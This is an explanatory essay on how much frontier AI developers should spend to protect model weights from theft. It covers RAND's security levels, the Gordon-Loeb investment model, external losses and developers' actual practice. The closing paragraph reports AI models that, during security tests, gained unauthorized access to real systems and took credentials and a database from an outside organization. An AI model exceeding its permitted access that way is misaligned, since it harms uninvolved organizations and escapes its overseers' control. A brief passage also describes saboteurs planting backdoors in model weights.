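# How much should be spent on securing frontier AI models, and who should pay

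## What is lost when a frontier model is stolen, and who bears the loss?

Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, hold model files that cost a great deal to make and very little to copy. If someone steals such a file, the company loses money, and people who never dealt with the company may lose too. What people and firms spend on security often differs from what would be best for everyone, a problem studied in the economics of information security, a field since around 2000. How much a developer should spend to prevent theft, and whether it should pay alone, depends on what the losses are and who bears them.

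### What the thief takes

A language model is a very long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output fits the training data well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, focused on weights largely because of cost. A rival who wants to rebuild a frontier model needs the computing power, data and know-how that went into it. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computers to run it on. The thief might be able to work out the architecture, the fixed structure that the weights fill, from the weights themselves. RAND estimated that running the model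 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token averages about three quarters of a word). These figures and models are now out of date, but making a model still costs vastly more than running a copy of it.

The police can't recover stolen weights as they would a stolen painting, because the developer still has its own copy and nobody can be sure how many others the thief has made. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. The public knows of few cases in which hostile outsiders stole weights, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from the autumn of 2026.

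When a model is stolen, its developer loses the control it has over misuse through its normal service. A customer who uses a model over the internet sends every request to the developer's machines, where the developer can monitor requests, refuse them and close the account. Anthropic did so with users whose work with its model Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The same article explains that this control disappears with open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, because users run them on their own hardware and can strip out the safeguards. A stolen model is in much the same position, except that at first only the thief has it.

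Sabotage differs from theft in that the saboteur leaves the model where it is and changes it, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden weakness to exploit later. Some defenses against theft don't prevent this. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the building makes stealing terabytes of weights slow and conspicuous, but it won't stop someone from altering a few of them on the spot. The losses are also distributed differently. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime, the company's profits are unaffected in peacetime.

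Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, lies somewhere between misuse and theft. It copies a model's capabilities without taking its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

An amateur and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defenses, so RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. The staff and budget figures below are upper bounds for a single operation, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND report on protecting research know-how.

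| Attacker class | Staff and time | Budget | Who this includes | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 person, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | 1 person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | 10 people, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, company insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people, one year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
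| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The budgets understate what the upper classes can do. A state also has infrastructure built over decades, legal cover and access to communications networks, none of which is included in the cost of an additional operation. The most capable states can run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, so a developer can't dismiss such attacks as rare. Insiders have far less money and expertise than the criminal syndicates in OC3, but they already have access. RAND put the two in the same class because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment.

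The levels are cumulative. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off laptops. At SL3 even authorized staff reach them only through software that makes copying hard, and the developer maintains two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, and except in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection.

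RAND describes its highest security level more cautiously than the others. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In mid-2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Nevo later wrote that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the top operations of the most capable states. A written standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now exists in a first revision, but a working SL5 data center is still some way off.

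The scale matches defenses to attackers, but it doesn't give the probability that a theft succeeds at each level, which an economist would need. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, while others thought no system could be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. RAND also declined to prescribe a level. A developer can learn from the report roughly what it takes to stop a criminal gang, but whether doing so is worth the money depends on the size of the loss.

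### Sorting the losses

The developer bears some of the loss. Most of this private loss is the loss of its lead over competitors. Whoever holds the weights has, in the words of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, "immediate, deployable capability" and can undercut the developer because they have no research costs to recover. The developer loses revenue if customers switch to the cheaper copy. Its reputation also suffers, since businesses give it confidential data and may hesitate to do so after a break-in. The developer must also pay for the investigation and repairs.

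The rest is external loss, which falls on everyone else:

- Misuse by the thief. Someone who runs the model without safeguards can use it against third parties, for example to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital need not ever have been a customer of the developer.
- Military advantage. A rival state can put the model to work in intelligence, cyber operations or weapons research, at the expense of the countries it competes with.
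- Wider proliferation. The first thief may sell the weights or publish them, and then a capability that took an OC5 operation to steal is available to people in OC1.

American politicians have begun to describe the loss in these terms. Alper reports that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of five AI companies that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with one click. These warnings are not measurements, but they describe losses that would fall on different people. Danger to humanity is almost entirely an external loss, while losing the lead over China would hurt both the country and the companies' shareholders.

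The developer's loss and the loss to outsiders don't have to be similar in size, because a lot depends on who the thief is. If an intelligence agency steals the weights and uses them secretly in its own laboratories, the developer might lose no customers and never find out, while other countries are worse off for years. If a commercial pirate instead sells cheap access to the same model and keeps the safeguards on, the developer could lose a large part of its revenue, while outsiders might be hardly worse off. Nevo argues that companies currently bear only a fraction of the potential harm from a compromise, which seems right for the intelligence agency but is much less obvious for the pirate.

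A model's theft may not always leave outsiders worse off overall, because it gives some of them cheaper or freer access. The external loss therefore has to be a net figure, harm to outsiders minus their gains. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter about open-weight models that wide access strengthens defenders and lets them find and fix vulnerabilities (CBS News describes the letter). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a related concession about algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress. They say that when broad improvements spread, the originator usually suffers commercially, but the net effect on society is "highly contested". If a customer saves a dollar by switching to a seller of the stolen model, the total should include both the developer's loss and the customer's gain.

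If the stolen model is mainly useful for drafting emails, the net loss could be close to zero, or the theft could even do more good than harm. If the model can help someone build a weapon, it's hard to see how cheaper access makes up for the danger. The estimate also depends on who makes it, because a government that cares only about its own citizens will leave out a foreign thief's gain and perhaps the harm to third countries.

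The line between private and external loss also depends partly on who is legally liable. If a court made the developer compensate the hospital, that part of the external loss would become private, though the damage to the hospital's computers would be the same.

### How much prevention is worth buying

A developer has to weigh the definite cost of security today against the loss from a theft that may never happen. The usual tool is the expected loss, which is the probability of theft multiplied by the loss it would cause.

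An invented example makes this concrete. Theft of a developer's model would cost the developer L = $5 billion and everyone else E = $20 billion. With baseline security, the probability of theft over a year is v = 0.3. If the developer spends a further z million dollars on security in that year, the probability falls to

v / (1 + 0.01z).

A formula like this, which links spending to the chance of a theft, is called a breach probability function. All the numbers are made up, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy. No developer has published figures like these.

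At baseline, the developer's expected loss from theft is 0.3 × $5 billion = $1.5 billion, and the expected loss to outsiders is 0.3 × $20 billion = $6 billion, for a total of $7.5 billion. The first $100 million of security spending halves the probability of theft to 0.15. The next halving takes another $200 million and the one after that another $400 million, since protection tends to get more expensive once the easy measures are in place.

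When should the developer stop? It is tempting to compare the whole security budget with the whole expected loss and to carry on as long as the budget is smaller. That goes too far, because the early dollars do most of the work and hide the waste in the later ones. The correct comparison is at the margin: spend until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. In the invented example, the next $1 million of spending has these effects:

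| Already spent | Probability of theft | Cut in the developer's expected loss | Cut in everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | $14.9 million | $74.3 million |
| $100 million | 15% | $3.7 million | $18.7 million |
| $300 million | 7.5% | $0.94 million | $4.7 million |

At $300 million, the developer has already spent slightly more than is in its own interest, because the next million would reduce its expected losses by only $940,000. That million would reduce the combined expected losses of the developer and outsiders by $4.7 million, so a planner who counts everybody's losses would keep spending. Each extra dollar lowers the probability of theft by the same amount for both. They reach different answers only because the developer multiplies that reduction by its own $5 billion loss, while the planner multiplies it by the total loss of $25 billion.

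The developer stops spending at the private optimum, which minimizes its security cost plus its own expected loss. A 2002 result shows that, for a broad class of formulas relating spending to risk, this optimum is at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the developer's expected loss without extra security. A planner would stop at the social optimum, which minimizes the security cost plus the expected loss to everyone. The social optimum is higher whenever the external loss is positive and further spending still lowers the risk.

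The marginal rule makes two assumptions. The first is that a 30 percent chance of losing $5 billion is as bad as a sure loss of $1.5 billion, which is reasonable for a company that could survive the larger loss but less so for one that would go bankrupt. The second is that a developer can buy security a little at a time. This is true of some measures, such as extra monitoring or another round of testing, but an isolated facility of the SL5 kind is closer to all-or-nothing, because it gives no protection until the developer has paid for all of it. The developer therefore has to decide whether to build it at all, rather than whether to spend one more dollar. Suppose that in the invented example such a facility were the only protection available and removed all risk of theft. If it cost between $1.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year, the developer would be right to turn it down even though society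 would benefit from having it built.

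## How much should a developer spend if it counts only its own losses?

To turn the marginal rule into an amount of money, a developer must know how quickly spending lowers its risk of theft. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) introduced the 37 percent limit and the model that most later work starts from.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb consider one firm that decides once, for a single period, how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information. Someone attacks with probability t. If the firm spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. A successful attack costs the firm λ. The firm can't influence t, so Gordon and Loeb combine it with the loss as L = tλ. In the invented example, assume someone is certain to attempt the theft during the year, so t = 1. Then the vulnerability v = 0.3 is also the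 probability of theft, and L is the full $5 billion.

Gordon and Loeb write the breach probability function as S(z, v) and make three assumptions about it:

- A perfectly safe asset stays safe whatever the firm spends: S(z, 0) = 0.
- Without extra spending the vulnerability stays as it was: S(0, v) = v.
- Every extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. With enough money the firm can push the probability as close to zero as it likes, though never all the way.

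The function must also be smooth, with a continuous second derivative. Even the first dollar does some good, which makes sense if the firm already has security staff and equipment and is only adding to them. Finally, the firm is risk-neutral, so only the expected loss matters to it.

The firm chooses z to make its expected net benefit as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

The first term is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is its cost. At the best amount, z*, the following first-order condition holds:

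−(dS/dz) · L = 1

This formula expresses the marginal rule. If even the first dollar spent on security prevents less than a dollar of loss, the firm should spend nothing.

These assumptions allow many different curves, so Gordon and Loeb worked out the answer for two families of them:

- First family: S = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
- Second family: S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

The constants α and β describe how productive security spending is. The formula in the invented example belongs to the first family, with β = 1 and α = 0.01 when z is in millions of dollars.

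### The example on both curves

For the first family, the first-order condition in the example is 15 / (1 + 0.01z)² = 1. So 1 + 0.01z equals the square root of 15, about 3.87, and z is about 287. The developer spends $287 million, or 19 percent of its expected loss of $1.5 billion, and the probability of theft falls from 30 to about 7.7 percent. The remaining expected loss is $387 million. Security spending and the remaining expected loss total about $675 million, less than half the expected loss without extra security.

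If the second family describes the developer's situation better, the probability of theft after spending is 0.3^(0.01z + 1). The optimum is then about $240 million, or 16 percent of the expected loss, and spending that much lowers the probability of theft to 1.7 percent. The developer spends less and ends up safer than on the first curve because later spending reduces risk more effectively. Each million removes about 1.2 percent of the remaining risk, however much the developer has already spent. On the first curve, the first million removes about 1 percent of the remaining risk and the 287th only about a quarter of 1 percent.

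The two curves give fairly similar budgets at a vulnerability of 30 percent, but they diverge when the asset is harder to defend. The table keeps the loss at $5 billion and changes only v. The percentages in brackets are shares of the expected loss, vL.

| Baseline probability of theft | Best spending, first family | Best spending, second family |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $287 million (19%) | $240 million (16%) |
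| 50% | $400 million (16%) | $412 million (16%) |
| 90% | $571 million (13%) | $1,477 million (33%) |
| 95% | $589 million (12%) | $1,736 million (37%) |
| 98% | $600 million (12%) | $0 |

On the second curve, the best amount rises with v to more than $1.7 billion, then drops to zero once v passes about 0.98, because a number close to 1 hardly changes when you raise it to a higher power. Halving the risk would take $58 million at v = 0.3 but $3.4 billion at v = 0.98. The developer then spends nothing, because the first million would prevent only about $990,000 of expected loss and each further million would prevent less.

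Gordon and Loeb's example of such an asset is the news that a company is trying to sell one of its divisions. So many people inside and outside the company know about it that monitoring them all would cost more than it could save. In their illustration with a potential loss of $400,000, spending was worthwhile only for vulnerabilities between about 10 and 70 percent.

A developer might see its weights in the same way if it believed that a top intelligence agency would get in regardless of its defenses. On the second curve, it should then spend nothing against that agency, even though the loss would be just as large. It would still have good reason to spend money on defenses against criminals and dishonest employees. The conclusion about the agency depends heavily on the curve, since on the first one the same developer should spend $600 million. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for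 Information Security Investment*, sees no reason to assume that any function in either family describes how a real vulnerability declines.

### Where the 37 percent comes from

Gordon and Loeb asked how large optimal spending can get as a share of the expected loss. In the first family, the highest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1). This is 25 percent for β = 1 and 30 percent for β = 2, and it approaches 1/e, about 36.8 percent, as β grows. In the second family, the share is ln(x)/x, where x = −αvL ln(v), and it reaches its maximum of 1/e when x = e.

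Two rather different formulas have the same limit because in both, each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that the limit holds for every breach probability function that has this property, called "log-convexity", and never rises with spending.

The proof is short. Call the expected loss that remains at the optimum R. The last dollar prevents one dollar of loss, so it removes a fraction 1/R of what is left. Because of log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction of what was left at the time. The whole amount z* must therefore have shrunk the expected loss by a factor of at least e^(z*/R), which gives

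vL ≥ R · e^(z*/R).

Writing y for z*/R and rearranging, we get

z*/(vL) ≤ y · e^(−y).

The right side is at most 1/e, and it equals 1/e only at y = 1, when the developer's spending equals its remaining expected loss.

Lelarge gives one situation in which security spending would be log-convex in practice. Suppose a firm can choose from a list of independent protections, each of which multiplies the attacker's chance of success by some factor. If the firm buys the best value first, later dollars buy a smaller percentage reduction than earlier ones. The argument requires that the firm can buy a fraction of a protection, though Lelarge remarks that discrete investments are often more natural. It also requires that the protections be independent. A lock and an alarm might each stop half of all burglars, but if the burglars who can pick the lock can also disable the alarm, the second device adds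 nothing.

Even if part of the risk remains however much a developer spends, the optimal spending in Gordon and Loeb's first family is still below 37 percent of the expected loss.

### Curves that break the limit

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every function that satisfies their assumptions. Willemson showed that it doesn't. He started from a curve on which the firm can buy complete security at a price b:

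S = v(1 − z/b)^k for spending below b, and zero from there on.

On this curve, the best spending can be as high as ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss. This share approaches 50 percent as k falls toward 2, though k must stay above 2 to meet the smoothness requirement. If complete security in the invented example cost $1.5 billion and k were barely above 2, the developer should spend about $750 million, which would reduce the probability of theft to 7.5 percent.

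This curve breaks one of the original assumptions because the risk reaches zero. Willemson fixed this by replacing the part of the curve beyond the optimum with a tail that approaches zero but never reaches it. He also questioned whether the second derivative has to be continuous. Without that requirement, k can be anything above 1, and the optimal share can approach 100 percent. At k = 1.1 it is already 79 percent.

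With Willemson's curves, the firm's best level of spending exceeds the limit because the curves aren't log-convex. As the firm gets close to complete security, each additional dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk, so it makes sense to keep spending.

Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* and reported that spending can also exceed 37 percent when returns don't diminish from the first dollar, as on an S-shaped curve, where the first dollars do little and later ones do a lot. They also credit the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov with showing that log-convexity is necessary for the 37 percent limit. Lelarge's proof establishes only that it is sufficient, and an optimum can be below 37 percent without it. In the example, a facility that removed the whole risk for $300 million would violate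 log-convexity but cost only 20 percent of the expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb had already pointed out in a footnote that start-up costs raise the share. If the developer had to pay a fixed $400 million before the first curve applied, its best total spending would be $687 million, or 46 percent of its expected loss. If the fixed cost were just below about $825 million, the best total would be 74 percent of the expected loss. Above that point, the developer should spend nothing.

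These results all assume that the attacker's behavior is fixed. If the attacker responds to the firm's defenses, the firm may rationally spend up to the whole potential loss, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022).

### Security against states comes in large pieces

Protecting model weights against the most capable states seems closer to a step measure, which does nothing until the developer has paid its full cost, than to a measure whose benefit rises smoothly with spending. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on requirements that developers have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. Adding such features later often works less well. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only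 way to get it.

The problem is worse because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If a developer runs its model in ten data centers and secures nine, a state that can break into the tenth can steal the full weights. A strong network also doesn't help much if an unvetted employee can carry the weights out. So a developer can spend a large sum in small steps and get almost no benefit against this class of attacker until it closes the last gap.

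Gordon and Loeb anticipated part of this objection. They argued that although a firm may commit to security in large pieces, it usually pays gradually and can reverse some decisions, for instance by selling equipment. Paying gradually smooths the spending, but a facility still provides no protection until it is finished.

Some of the spending needed to reach SL5 is useful even if a developer never gets there, though. Vetting and monitoring staff also helps against criminals and ordinary insiders, and a developer that stops at SL4 still has protection against many state-sponsored groups. The step up to SL5 may also be getting smaller. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models and says that developers can build them today with proven technologies. A developer could put its most dangerous model in one of these without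 rebuilding everything else, as long as no copy remained on a less secure training cluster.

Suppose that in the invented example a facility costs $1.2 billion a year and ends the risk of theft. If nothing else works, the developer builds it, because the cost is less than its expected loss of $1.5 billion. It spends 80 percent of its expected loss, more than twice the supposed limit, and comes out $300 million ahead. The facility would have to remove at least 80 percent of the risk to pay for itself, and RAND, which describes SL5 cautiously, doesn't guarantee that it would.

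If cheaper measures also work, the developer has an alternative to the facility. The most it should then pay for the facility is the amount it would do best to spend on ordinary security instead, plus the expected loss that would remain. The table assumes that ordinary security follows the first curve for whatever part of the 30 percent risk it can affect and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Part of the risk that ordinary security can reduce | Most the developer should pay for the facility | Share of expected loss |
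|---|---|---|
| All 30 percentage points | $675 million | 45% |
| 20 of the 30 points | $1,032 million | 69% |
| None | $1,500 million | 100% |

Even in the first row, the facility can be worth more than 37 percent of the expected loss. But if it costs $1.2 billion, the developer should build it only in the last case. The argument for building such a facility therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from attackers ordinary security can't stop. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed about how large that share is.

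The price should also include indirect costs, such as slower work. Gordon and Loeb give the extreme example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is safe but useless. Isolating a developer's network is less extreme, but it can still slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protecting research know-how against highly capable states could mean restricting remote work, travel and communication. If such rules delayed a new model by a month, the lost revenue would be part of z.

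### A limit is not a budget

Many people know only the number from the Gordon–Loeb result. ActiveCyber, a cybersecurity website, calls the model the "golden rule-of-thumb metric" for security spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to controls on AI agents, concludes that the budget should not exceed a third of the expected harm, and describes spending more as over-insuring.

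Using 37 percent as a target wastes money even on the curves for which Gordon and Loeb proved the limit. In the example, 37 percent of the expected loss is $552 million, but the developer should spend only $287 million. The extra $265 million would prevent only $157 million of expected loss. No other fixed percentage would work either, because the best share changes with the size of the expected loss. On the example's curve, a developer with an expected loss of $100 million should spend nothing extra. At $400 million it should spend $100 million, or 25 percent, the highest share this curve allows. At $10 billion it should spend $900 million, or 9 percent.

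Another mistake is to take the percentage of the asset's value instead of the expected loss, vL. Thirty-seven percent of the $5 billion that a theft would cost is $1.84 billion, which is more than the developer expects to lose if it adds no security. The limit also covers only spending beyond the security already in place, so a developer can't apply it to its whole security budget.

Using 37 percent as a universal ceiling is also wrong. As *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) notes, the limit doesn't follow from Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions. If nothing cheaper worked, a board that rejected the $1.2 billion facility only because it cost more than 37 percent of the expected loss would give up $300 million. The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2024) gives better advice. It says that there is no "silver bullet" for finding the right amount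 and that a firm should compare marginal costs with marginal benefits.

Gordon and Loeb also excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model, because a firm facing a loss that large would no longer be risk-neutral and would pay extra to avoid the risk. A developer in that position should spend more than the amounts calculated here.

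## Do developers spend less than society would want?

In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, now writing with Lucyshyn and Zhou, extended their model to losses that fall outside the firm. The change to the mathematics is small. A planner replaces L with L + E and chooses z to maximize

[v − S(z, v)] · (L + E) − z.

The planner spends until one more dollar reduces total expected loss by one dollar, so −(dS/dz) · (L + E) = 1. The 37 percent limit still holds for log-convex curves, but it now applies to everyone's expected loss, so each extra dollar of expected external loss raises the limit on worthwhile spending by about 37 cents.

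### The gap in the invented example

On the first curve, the planner's condition becomes 75 / (1 + 0.01z)² = 1, which gives a social optimum of about $766 million. The developer counts only its own $5 billion loss, so it spends $287 million. The combined loss is five times the developer's, but the social optimum is only 2.7 times what the developer spends, because on this curve the optimal value of 1 + 0.01z grows with the square root of the loss.

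| Yearly cost (rounded) | Private optimum | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $287 million | $766 million |
| Developer's remaining expected loss | $387 million | $173 million |
| Outsiders' remaining expected loss | $1,549 million | $693 million |
| Total | $2,224 million | $1,632 million |

The developer's private choice leaves society about $590 million a year worse off than the social optimum. Moving to the optimum would cost the developer a net $265 million and save outsiders $856 million. Outsiders could in principle pay the developer for the extra security and still be better off, but they are scattered, and many of them don't know that a theft could hurt them.

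The socially optimal amount of security spending is 10 percent of the expected loss to everyone, including the developer, but 51 percent of the developer's own expected loss. A board that applied the 37 percent limit to the company's losses alone would reject that amount as too high.

How much the developer underspends depends on the size of the external loss. If outsiders stood to lose $5 billion instead of $20 billion, the private choice would cost society only $66 million. If they stood to lose $100 billion, it would cost almost $5 billion. On the second curve, where later spending is more effective, the social optimum is $374 million, the private optimum is $240 million, and the private choice costs society about $199 million. The developer underspends on both curves, but nobody could say by how much without knowing which curve is closer to the truth.

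With a step measure, the developer may buy nothing. For example, an isolated facility that ends the risk for $2 billion a year costs more than the developer expects to lose, but far less than society as a whole expects to lose. If no other measure works, the developer's refusal to pay for the facility leaves society $5.5 billion a year worse off.

If ordinary security can reduce the whole risk along the first curve, the best amount to spend on it plus the remaining loss comes to $1.63 billion, so society should also turn down the $2 billion facility. But once about 1.7 of the 30 percentage points of risk come from attackers that ordinary security can't stop, the facility is worth its price to society. The developer should refuse to pay that price even if all 30 points come from such attackers.

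### Why customers don't close the gap

A developer that stops spending at $287 million has done what is best for its shareholders. Writing about American business generally, the Council of Economic Advisers said in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity.

Customers may not fully correct this, because they can't see how much a developer spends on security. A bank that sends confidential data to a developer has a reason to pay more for a secure one, and the higher price would give the developer a reason to account for part of the bank's risk. But the bank can't tell which developers are spending more. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, models firms that protect both themselves and their clients, where clients can't observe the spending. The firms try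 to attract clients by signaling how much they invest, but they still invest too little.

This second cause of underspending concerns people who do business with the firm. Better information would help them, because they could take their business elsewhere, but it would do little for a hospital that has never been a customer.

### Spending more or deploying less

A firm can also reduce its expected loss by using a risky technology less. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, modeled a firm that makes both choices at once. It decides how widely to deploy AI in its own operations (α) and how much to spend on defending it (d). The probability of a breach is

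α / (α + d),

so wider deployment gives attackers more ways in. The damage from a breach is λαθ, where θ is the AI's capability and λ measures how severe breaches are in that line of business. Capability enters because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems broader access to data and more authority to act, faster than they improve their controls. The firm weighs all this against the productivity that AI brings.

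When λθ is above 1, the firm does best by buying √(λθ) − 1 units of defense for every unit of deployment. Below that level, it does best by buying none. Choi then adds outsiders, who lose e dollars for each dollar the firm loses. A planner in charge of both decisions makes the same choices as a firm whose λ is (1 + e) times as large. The planner deploys less than the firm and defends each unit of deployment better.

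In Choi's illustration for financial services, outsiders lose as much from a breach as the firm does. The firm deploys AI at an intensity of 1.84, compared with the 4 it would choose if breaches didn't exist. A regulator who could limit deployment but had no control over defense would cut the intensity to 0.26. Choi's formulas give 0.53 for a planner who controlled both. This planner would spend more than twice as much on defense per unit of deployment as the firm does, but about 40 percent less in total, because it would deploy much less AI. A small security budget is therefore weak evidence that a firm neglects outsiders, unless one also knows how much AI the firm deploys.

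These numbers illustrate Choi's model and aren't estimates for any real bank. The model also covers breaches at companies that use AI, rather than the theft of a developer's weights. A developer faces a similar choice when it decides how many data centers should hold a copy of the weights or how many employees can reach them. But in Choi's formula the damage grows with deployment, whereas a thief needs only one complete copy to have all the weights, however many copies the developer keeps. The formula therefore applies less well to developers than the general point does, which is that a company that ignores outsiders' losses will tend to expose too much as well as protect too little.

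### What developers do

Testing the theory directly would require knowing each developer's security budget, how much risk that spending removes, and how much a theft would cost society as a whole. Outsiders have none of these figures, so the evidence on how developers behave is indirect.

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) argued that market incentives may not be enough to make developers secure their models adequately, especially against states. Developers are racing each other, and security costs money and slows them down. Former employees have described a lax approach to safety and security, which they attributed to a desire not to slow progress. Several developers have published frameworks in which they promise stronger protection as their models become more capable, but no law requires them to keep these promises. The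 frameworks also differ in how they measure capability, when they require more security and which controls they then call for.

Mitch and colleagues also gave the opposing case, which is that developers want to protect their intellectual property and reputation, and that many have the money and expertise to do so without government help. The report supported its doubts with testimony and an account of incentives. Mitch and colleagues also studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, whose overseers had concluded that market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate safeguards. The overseers' conclusion is a reason to take the worry seriously, but it is little evidence of how much AI companies spend.

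The published commitments have become weaker in places. In May 2025, Anthropic put into effect a stricter security standard, ASL-3, which aims to stop most attackers but excludes state programs that specifically target the company. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard to also exclude insiders who can request access to the systems that process model weights. This exemption is large because an outsider who takes over such an insider's account may get the same access.

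The safety policies in force at that time also left developers room to do less. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI reserved a similar right, provided it announced the change and remained more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind described its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry. A company that expects its rivals to skimp on safeguards has reason to write such clauses, but they make the promised spending depend on what competitors do.

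Weakening a commitment doesn't prove that a company spends too little, because the original commitment may have been stricter than society would want. But the change does suggest that when a commitment is expensive to meet, weakening it is easier than lowering the cost.

By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers at roughly SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. It also listed three lapses at Anthropic that spring. A misconfigured content management system revealed the existence of the company's Mythos Preview model before the planned announcement. Someone mistakenly published the source code of the company's programming tool, Claude Code. Then a group of unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. None of these was a reported theft of model weights, but weak control over contractors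 is one way a developer could lose them.

The security level that developers have reached fits a prediction from a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, by Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team. He said that developers' own incentives might take them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. His rough guess was that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. The externality argument implies the same pattern, since a self-interested developer will defend far more thoroughly against commercial thieves than against spies, who mostly hurt other people.

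However, another explanation for the absence of SL5 is that nobody knew how to build it. RAND considered it out of reach in mid-2024, so a planner wouldn't have bought it either. Its absence only becomes good evidence of underspending as the technology becomes available. SL4 is a better test for now. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported that Anthropic had adopted one SL4 measure, which lets machines run only approved programs. Anthropic had also limited the rate at which data can leave its network, although not yet in hardware, which SL4 requires. So developers have begun to go beyond SL3, even if slowly.

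### Evidence that developers do spend

Developers care about keeping their models to themselves. The newsletter article *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that in April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to share intelligence about Chinese companies that were distilling their models. Anthropic had traced 16 million unauthorized exchanges to about 24,000 fake accounts. The cooperation of three fierce competitors shows that they think the private loss from copying is large, but it is weak evidence of how large the external loss is. Distillation gives a rival something to sell, so a developer would fight it even if it cared about nobody else.

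In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during an earlier companywide push, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It had also reduced the number of people with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and it now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters unless someone has allowed it. Both measures make the weights harder to steal. Taking 150 engineers off products is expensive, but nobody can turn the number into a value for z without knowing how long they stayed or how many of them worked on security.

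*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) opened with three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, because a testing environment that should have been offline was connected to the internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reported that a model took credentials and a database from one outside organization. The organizations harmed had no part in the tests. The earliest break-in was in April, but Anthropic found the break-ins only in late July, when it checked its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that a mainstream cybersecurity company that made such mistakes could face lawsuits and regulatory action.

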